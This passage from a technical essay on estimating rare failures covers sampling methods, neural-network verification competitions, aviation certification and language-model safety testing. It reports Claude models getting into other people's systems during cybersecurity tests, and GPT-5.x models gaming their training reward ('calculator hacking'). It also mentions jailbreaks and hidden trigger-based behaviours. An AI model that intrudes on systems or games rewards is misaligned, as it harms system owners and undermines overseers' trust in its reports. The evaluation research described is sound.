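If each copy needs one new run per round, the calculation takes about 7,000 runs. Its standard error would be 24% if all the inputs in each round were independent, but it is somewhat larger because copies resemble one another. Plain sampling would need 62 million runs for an error of 24%. Subset simulation is less efficient here than importance sampling with a well-chosen q, but it doesn't require the analyst to know beforehand that hot weather is the problem. It does require an output that shows how close a run came to failing, because a pass or fail result alone gives no intermediate thresholds.

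### A second failing set

Now suppose the coolant freezes when z is below −4, and the output then jumps to 10. The chance of such cold weather is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the true unsafe share is 111 times higher than before. The machine is at its coolest when z is just above −4, so nothing in the output suggests a problem nearby.

The analyst who draws z from a distribution centred on 5 will almost certainly never see the coolant freeze, because z falls below −4 about once in 10¹⁹ runs. The 568 runs again give about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a standard error of about 10%. In theory the estimate is still correct on average, because one of those rare runs would have an enormous weight. Corso and colleagues point out that large weights can reveal a badly chosen q, but that check fails here because the runs with enormous weights don't occur.

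Subset simulation usually fails in the same way. There is a 97% chance that none of the first 1,000 runs has frozen coolant. All the copies then start in warm weather, and small steps can't take them to the cold end of the range without passing through outputs below the threshold. The estimate is again about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If one of the first runs has frozen coolant, its copies soon replace the rest and the estimate is typically about 0.001, some 30 times too high. Repeating the whole calculation is a weak check, because there is a 73% chance that ten independent analysts would all miss the cold weather and agree on the wrong number.

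Corso and colleagues mention a remedy from Uesato and others, which is to combine the importance-sampling estimate with a plain one. If a tenth of the inputs come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and enough runs will eventually hit a failing set that the importance sampling missed. But the analyst would need about 946,000 runs in total for a 95% chance of seeing the coolant freeze at least once. Finding failures that nobody has thought of and the output doesn't foreshadow still takes the large number of runs that plain sampling needs.

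### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

An analyst who can't choose the inputs, or has only a record of past operation, may try to extrapolate from the highest outputs observed. The usual method is to set a high threshold and fit a curve to the amounts by which outputs exceed it. For many common distributions, as the threshold rises, the probability that an excess is greater than t approaches the form

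(1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. If ξ is positive, very large excesses remain fairly likely. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−t/σ). If ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum that no output can exceed.

Suppose the analyst has 10,000 runs of the machine and uses the hottest 100. The threshold is about 2.33, and these runs exceed it by about 0.34 on average. The next table gives the estimated probability of exceeding 5 for three curves that all match this average.

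| Shape ξ | Highest possible output | Estimated probability of exceeding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| −0.1 | 6.05 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| −0.2 | 4.36 | 0 |

The true probability of overheating is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the first estimate is 13 times too high, the second is about nine times too low, and the third is zero, although overheating can happen. With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data barely distinguish neighbouring rows. An engineer should therefore report the whole range of estimates. Extrapolating a shorter distance, say to an output of 3.5, would give much more consistent estimates.

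More data would narrow that range but would not account for the frozen coolant. There is a 73% chance that none of the 10,000 runs includes it, in which case the fit describes only overheating. Even the highest estimate in the table is more than eight times lower than the true unsafe share. The extrapolation assumes that unseen failures belong to the same tail as the high recorded outputs.

That assumption is easiest to defend when the same physical process produces both near misses and violations, such as when a river that has often risen close to the top of a flood wall eventually rises over it. It is much harder to defend for a fault in software or control logic, which can turn an ordinary output into a violation with no near misses beforehand.

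## Neural networks: test accuracy and proofs over a region

An image classifier can correctly label a photograph and every randomly altered copy tested, but still mislabel a copy that a person can't tell from the original. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. It is a counterexample in a small region around the photograph, and random sampling almost never finds it.

A simple classifier shows why. Suppose an image is 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each), each between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255. The classifier adds some of the numbers, subtracts the others, adds a constant, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. For one photograph of a cat, the total is 6. Random noise of up to 2/255 on each number typically moves the total by only about 0.25, because the changes mostly cancel. The probability that the total falls to zero is below 10⁻⁴¹.

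Someone who knows which numbers the classifier adds and which it subtracts can choose changes that all lower the total. Changing half of the numbers this way, by one step of 1/255 each, lowers the total by 1,536/255, or 6.02, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat". With d numbers, the combined effect of random changes grows in proportion to √d and that of coordinated changes in proportion to d, so the difference between them is greater for larger images.

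Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in real networks in 2013, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They searched near an image for the change that most increased the network's error, and found changes that people could hardly see but that led to a wrong label. A second network trained on different data often mislabeled the same altered images.

### Ordinary and certified accuracy

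A classifier f is locally robust at an image x, with radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no number differs from x by more than ε.

Robustness at an image x is safety over a region, where the region is a small ball around x and a violation is any change of label. (The ball is a box when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel.) A failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust at x, because any search can miss a violation. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on the share of images at which a classifier is both correct and robust, and proofs give a lower bound, called certified accuracy.

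Certified accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy, even for networks trained to be easy to prove robust. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for six such networks, which they describe as state of the art. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A program tried to prove local robustness at 10,000 test images per network, spending up to 1,000 seconds on each.

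| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

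For the first network, the true share of images that are correct and robust lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on the undecided cases. For the wide network in the second row, it lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, so that network's lower certified accuracy doesn't show that it is less robust. It may only be harder to analyse. Training for robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy. Networks trained without it label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

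### Inputs far from any test image

A proof of local robustness covers only the ball around one image. At a radius of 2/255, the balls around all 10,000 test images together fill less than one part in 10⁵⁵³⁹ of the space of possible images. Most of that space is static, but it also includes ordinary photographs that lie outside the balls. If a test image shows a cat, a second photograph of the cat taken a moment later is outside them, because shifting a picture by one pixel changes many of its pixel values by far more than 2/255. A network could mislabel every such photograph and all the proofs would still hold.

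If the test images are a random sample of the images the network will be given, 66.0% certified accuracy on 10,000 of them supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 65.2% of future images also lie in a ball that the program can certify. This claim covers every input inside a certified ball, but only some of the balls can be certified, and it does not apply if the images in use come from a different source.

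An operator could instead run the proof on each new image as it arrives. A successful proof would show that the network assigns the same label throughout the ball around that image, but not that the label is correct, because nobody has supplied the correct one.

Some researchers choose regions that better describe realistic changes. The competition includes a task in which a camera moves slightly in a room, and another in which a second network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit. These regions can also be very small, and some of the camera movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre.

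### Proving a small network safe by hand

Programs that look for such proofs are called verifiers. They work from the network's equations, so they are not limited to what runs can show. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. It computes a + b and a − b, replaces each result with 0 if it is negative, and subtracts both from 2.5:

m = 2.5 − max(0, a + b) − max(0, a − b).

The label is "cat" if m is positive. The operation max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums with a ReLU after each sum.

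Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and m is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. This bound doesn't prove that m is always positive. It is lower than the true minimum because a + b and a − b cannot both be 2.

A verifier can keep track of the connection between the two sums by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never more than z/2 + 1. The two ReLUs together are therefore at most

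(a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2,

where b has cancelled out. This is at most 3, so m is at least −0.5. The bound is better but still inconclusive.

The verifier then branches on whether each sum is positive or negative. Once it has fixed these signs, every ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or gives 0, so the network becomes linear.

| a + b | a − b | m | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|
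| positive | positive | 2.5 − 2a | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | 2.5 − a − b | 0.5 |
| negative | positive | 2.5 − a + b | 0.5 |
| negative | negative | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The four cases cover all the inputs, and m is positive in each, so the label is "cat" over the whole region. Splitting the range of b and using interval arithmetic on each piece would also work but would need at least five equal pieces.

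A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rarely have to check more than a tiny fraction of them. In a small region the inputs to most ReLUs never change sign, and line bounds often settle a case before the verifier has split all the remaining ReLUs. But the general problem is NP-hard, so some networks still take too long to verify.

How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network represents its function. Relusplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more ReLUs whose inputs change sign over the region, which makes the same property harder to prove.

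### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Verifiers had an early success with ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. Its developers had a table of advice of about two gigabytes, and they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and scores five turn advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

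In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. While searching for a violation, Reluplex temporarily allowed a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, and split into cases only when it could not easily repair the inconsistency. One property they checked was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value. The region is a range of flight situations rather than a small ball around a test case. An engineer can describe such a region because the network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning.

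Checking the original properties took between seconds and days, and some runs did not finish. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT, one of the three, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. Each proof covers a single decision, but whether two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter also depends on how they respond to a sequence of decisions.

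### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verifiers entered the main track of VNN-COMP in 2026, compared with eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The track grew from 16 groups of problems to 24, with 3,373 problems in all. Each problem consists of a network, a region, a requirement and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and an incorrect result loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16.

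The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two developers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92.1%. PyRAT came third with 79.4%.

The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to about 138 million. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the groups.

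| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
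| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its regions vary only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and much harder, because they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. For the traffic signs, the tools settled 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and proved no region safe.

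The 93.8% does not estimate how often verification succeeds in general, because almost a third of the problems come from the sentence classifier alone, and the proposers of some image tasks removed the problems that a simple method could prove.

Finding counterexamples was much easier than finding proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, follows the slope of the network's output to look for a violation, then attempts a proof using linear bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Trusting a failed search is still dangerous. In a group of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none.

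### Incorrect results

Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result in the main track. Ladner and colleagues count false claims of proof together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so the totals don't show how many unsafe regions each tool reported as safe. Agate had 955 incorrect results, but its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, the winner had one and Vibecheck had none.

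SobolBox comes closest to the sampling methods of the earlier sections. It treats the network as a black box, runs it at spread-out inputs, then searches near the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs. It reports a region as safe if all the outputs it found stay within the limits. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a sound proof. In a task with four inputs, it settled all 60 problems correctly. In an image-generation task, it gave two incorrect results and found 10 counterexamples, while the leading tools found 12.

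A false proof can also go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT settled only 49 of 200. The organisers accept a claim of safety unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and none did, so ACT received full points. But the people who proposed the vision transformer task had already removed most problems for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the task may not expose unsound verifiers.

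Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of each operation. Very close to the boundary between two labels, a network may therefore violate a requirement when run on a computer, even though a verifier has correctly proved it for the exact formula. The organisers now check each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

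### A verified controller with an unverified camera

Engineers may be able to verify some networks in a larger system but have to make assumptions about others. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline using sonar. They used a verifier to show that the vehicle would meet its requirements with a neural network as its controller. A second network, which estimates the pipeline's distance and direction from sonar images, was too complex to include, so they assumed that its error always stays within a fixed bound.

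The proof therefore covers every sonar error up to that bound but none above it. In murky water the error may be larger, and the vehicle could then hit an obstacle despite the proof. Ruchkin and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions while the vehicle is moving and estimating the probability that the currently relevant ones still hold. For example, when the vehicle has detected an obstacle, how often the detector misses obstacles doesn't matter, but the error in the distance does.

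Another option is to give the network less authority. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) discuss a monitor that checks each action a network proposes and hands control to a simpler system if the action would be unsafe. Engineers can then apply traditional methods to the monitor and the simpler system. Rueß and Burton consider this kind of approach suitable only for a fairly small class of systems, because it limits the autonomy that was the reason for using AI.

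### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random runs to support a claim about every input in a ball. The claim concerns a new classifier, which an engineer builds from the original one so that it cannot change abruptly. It therefore does not contradict the argument that no finite set of runs can support such a claim about the original classifier.

The new classifier g gives an image x the label that the original classifier f is most likely to give after random noise is added to x. The noise on each pixel value is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In practice, g runs f on many noisy copies of x and uses the most common label as an estimate. If f mislabels only a tiny patch of images, few noisy copies land in that patch, so the label from g doesn't change.

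Suppose f answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. If x moves by a distance δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the share can fall. The fall is greatest when f answers "cat" on exactly one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The share is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This stays above one half as long as δ is less than

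R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Every image within a distance R of x therefore gets the label "cat" from g, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

The analyst doesn't know p but can bound it by counting. Suppose f answers "cat" for all of 100,000 independent noisy copies, and the analyst accepts an error probability of 0.001. As in the sign test, the lower bound on p solves

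p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001,

which gives p = 0.999931. The corresponding value of Φ⁻¹ is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. For an image of 3,072 numbers, a ball of this size includes changing every number by 8.7/255, or changing three of them from black to white.

Extra runs add little to the radius. It would be 2.4 if 10 million copies all agreed. Disagreement reduces it much faster, to about 1.1 if only 99% of the 100,000 copies agree.

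Smoothing leaves the labels of the linear classifier at the start unchanged and does not make it any less fragile. With noise of 0.5, its total varies with a standard deviation of 27.7, and only 58.6% of noisy copies keep the label "cat". That share gives a radius of 0.108, which is exactly the distance to the nearest image with a total of zero. To get a radius of 1.9, developers have to train f to recognise images under very heavy noise, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean images somewhat.

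If p is at or above its bound, the claim about the ball holds for every image in it. But the bound may be too high, because the 100,000 noisy copies may be unusually favourable. This happens with a probability of at most 0.001 for each image, so an analyst who certifies 10,000 images should allow for up to about ten invalid radii. The deployed system can also make errors, because nobody can calculate g exactly. It has to estimate the most likely label from a limited number of noisy copies each time, and may occasionally get it wrong or give no answer.

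### All inputs in the ball, or nearly all

Some researchers think requiring the right label at every input in a ball is the wrong aim. They propose probabilistic robustness, which requires the right label on all but a small share of the ball. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues with introducing the idea. The field now has a standard benchmark, *PRBench* (2025).

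If nobody chooses the input maliciously, there is a strong case for tolerating errors on a small share of inputs. In the linear example, the share of noisy images that change the label is below 10⁻⁴¹, so no camera will ever produce one by accident. Training against the worst case to prevent such errors lowers accuracy on ordinary images, where mistakes are common. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls worst-case training "overly conservative" and reports that allowing a small share of errors reduces the loss of accuracy, both in theory and in experiments. The share is also easy to check. About 3,000 random runs without an error show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% for one image, however large the network, whereas a verifier may run out of time.

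The case for covering every input is strongest when someone has a reason to look for a failure. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations* concerns software that detects intruders in a computer network. An intruder chooses what to send, so the probability that random noise would produce the same data is irrelevant. A search can also lead to a failure without anyone intending it. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, a planner went straight to the one place where its model was wrong, because the error made that place look like a good choice.

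Even a small share of wrong labels can also be too large for a system that makes many decisions. If one noisy image in a million gets the wrong label and a camera takes 30 images a second, one image will be mislabeled about every nine hours. The share depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. Real disturbances such as glare or a dirty lens change many pixels together, so a share measured with independent noise may be a poor estimate of how often they cause wrong labels.

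The choice of standard should therefore depend on how inputs arise. For sensor noise that engineers have measured, it is reasonable to allow failures on a small share of inputs, provided the share is low enough for the number of decisions the system makes. If an attacker or an optimiser can choose the input, the system must be shown to be safe at every input in the ball, and the ball must be large enough to include the changes they can make.

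### Aviation guidance

Aviation authorities don't currently demand a proof for every input a network may receive, and they limit the use of networks where a failure would be most serious. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out its approach for a conference of aviation authorities in September. It wants more evidence where the safety risk is higher. It suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how they verified that a model generalises and is robust.

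Developers must first define the region. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that they must specify an operational design domain, as makers of automated vehicles do, for the part of the system that contains the network. They also use this domain to help decide which training data to collect.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the rest of EASA's guidance from manufacturers' point of view. Applicants must give a quantified bound on generalisation (how well the network performs on data it has not seen), typically by combining extensive tests with theoretical analysis. They must also show that the network tolerates small changes to its inputs and behaves acceptably in adverse conditions. A generalisation bound usually concerns the average error over a distribution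 of inputs, so a network can satisfy it and still fail at particular inputs.

Code coverage, a standard check for ordinary software, measures how much of a program's code its tests have exercised. It is of little use for neural networks because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note.

In aviation, software and hardware have assurance levels, with A for items whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA has said it will not initially accept machine learning in level A or B items. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proceeds case by case, starting with low-risk uses. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small level D network that recommends cruising altitudes, which the pilot is free to ignore.

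The FAA has also listed characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements. Two are sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes, and data completeness, which means that the data cover the domain of valid inputs. Together these resemble the earlier method of using runs and a Lipschitz constant to cover a region. The method could work for a network with five inputs, but not for one that takes a whole image.

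Much of this guidance is still in draft. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released for comment a new version of its technical guidance, which adds more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and more autonomous systems. A joint European and American industry standard, ED-324, will initially cover only levels C and D, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who expected it in mid-2026. EUROCAE's web page for WG 114, the European group working on the standard, gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

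## Language models and agents: when the region is every possible prompt

A verifier can take a small ball around a photograph and prove something about every image in it. Nobody has found an equally natural region for a language model. Users can type anything, so a developer who wants the model to be safe at every input has to take as the region every text the model accepts.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary and at most k tokens in a prompt, the number of possible prompts is V + V² + … + Vᵏ. Nearly all of them have the full length. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used small models with a vocabulary of 48,262, which gives these counts:

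| Maximum length | Possible prompts | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 31 hours |
| 4 tokens | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 172 years |
| 10 tokens | 6.9 × 10⁴⁶ | about 2 × 10³⁰ years |

Ten tokens make a short sentence, but prompts can be much longer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, give a limit of a million tokens for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts up to that length has about 4.7 million digits.

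The same prompt can lead to a harmless reply in one run and a harmful one in the next, because a model computes a probability for each possible next token and developers usually have it sample from these probabilities. To keep the definition y = C(x), we have to count the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input x.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, for example to run commands or browse the web. Its input includes the prompt and every file, web page and message that the tools return, which depend on what the agent did earlier. Whether its output is acceptable can depend on facts that aren't in any of this text. For example, a command that is harmless against a simulated computer would be an attack if the computer were real.

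### No nominal prompt and no agreed distribution

The usual definition of safety requires an expected input x₀, but text has no expected value. For example, no prompt is the average of a request for a recipe and a request for legal advice.

The most natural distribution is a record of what people have typed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Few outsiders could obtain such a record, but even they had to leave out business customers, temporary chats, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly. They also found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in service than when the next model replaced it, though changes OpenAI made in the meantime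 may explain part of this.

Past prompts are a poor guide to what an attacker will type. Wu and Hilton point out that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, can make a very rare kind of input common.

Distance between prompts is easy to define, for instance as the number of tokens that differ, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour should change. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one token and ought to reverse what the model does, while rephrasing a whole paragraph changes most of the tokens and ought to make no difference. A model whose behaviour changed only slightly with every small edit would be easy to prove things about, but it would fail to follow many instructions. Proofs of local robustness therefore do not carry over from images to text in any simple way.

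### One violation in a million uses

Suppose that one in a million uses, under some fixed distribution, produces a violation. A test of 1,000 prompts from that distribution has a 99.9% chance of finding no violations, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models handle billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation set contains hundreds or thousands.

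By the 3/ε rule, an evaluator needs about three million trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a model is unsafe on at most one in a million prompts. Such a model could still produce nearly 1,000 violations in a billion uses. To show that the expected number is below one, the evaluator would need about three billion clean trials, all drawn from the distribution of prompts the model will receive in use.

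Somebody also has to notice the violations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models got into other people's systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The fourth was among some relevant transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as severe.

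Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure is the rate at which Claude breaks into computers. The larger collection includes a great many tasks in which Claude had no opportunity to break into one.

### Estimating rare outputs in small models

Wu and Hilton asked how well one can estimate the probability of a very rare event without making enough runs to observe it. The event was a model outputting one particular token. They used models with one, two and four layers, set to always output the most probable next token. The inputs came from eight distributions simple enough to write down, such as random hexadecimal digits or English words in random order.

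To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ runs (65,536). In that many runs of plain sampling, the most common target has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and the rarest has a 0.007% chance. The measured probabilities are also rough for the rarest targets, which appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

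Two of their methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of input tokens that tend to favour the target, separately at each position. Like varying one input at a time, it can miss combinations, for example when the target appears only if the last two tokens match. The other method takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at each step and favouring prompts that give the target a high score.

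The remaining two methods extrapolate from numbers inside the model. Just before it produces an output, each of these models summarizes the prompt as a list of 512 numbers, called an activation. One method splits every activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method reports the share that would produce the target. The other method, a simple baseline, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

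Importance sampling did better than extrapolation overall, and both did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling returns zero unless it finds at least one prompt that produces the target. Extrapolation needs no such prompt, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be even if they are uncorrelated.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found both weaknesses in practice. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, and the splitting method tended to overestimate. They also objected to the 2024 paper's comparison of the methods because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

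Their own method applies subset simulation to activations instead of prompts. There may be no prompt that produces the resulting activations, so the estimate is only as accurate as the fitted distribution of which activations are likely. As with the frozen coolant, the estimate can completely miss a failure whose activations look nothing like the sampled ones.

Which method comes out ahead depends on the cost of being wrong. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

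p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Under penalties like this, the splitting method can score better because its errors are mostly overestimates, which a safety team would often prefer to underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, their new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one.

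This is careful work on a much easier problem than the one developers face. The researchers wrote the input distributions themselves, and whether a model output a given token is a matter of fact. Developers don't know the distribution of prompts, and they have to judge meaning to decide whether a model helped someone commit fraud.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues worked with full-sized models and used information that is lost in a pass-or-fail test. A query that got a harmless reply may still have had a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Because a model computes a probability for every token, one can calculate the probability of a specific harmful reply directly, without repeated sampling.

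The riskiest queries matter most, so the method forecasts how high the highest elicitation probabilities will be in a larger sample. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics behind the tail-fitting method described earlier, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−k),

with constants c and k that the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the evaluation set.

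Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier size, and under the formula it shrinks by the same factor for each further tenfold increase in n. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. An evaluator who ran 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful reply, yet could predict that somebody who tries 100,000 will find a query that produces one about once in 60 attempts.

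Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so if that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

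A low maximum probability of a harmful reply to any one prompt isn't enough for safety at scale. If 100,000 independent queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%.

The forecasts assume that the evaluation queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the replies they got. A model can also have a behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. If ordinary testing misses that trigger, the ten highest values would not reflect the behaviour.

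### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to bring the test distribution closer to actual use. They took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. After release, they measured how often each kind occurred in real traffic and compared those rates with the test results.

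For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Both figures cover only the kinds of content where the two could be compared.

Predicting the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they came closer in 8 of 11 categories where the rate changed. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

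To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the large errors remained. They came from differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently, not from changes in what users typed. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, which is the upper bound the rule of three gives after 100,000 trials without a failure. A misbehaviour just below that threshold could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for rare and severe failures.

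### The July 2026 incident

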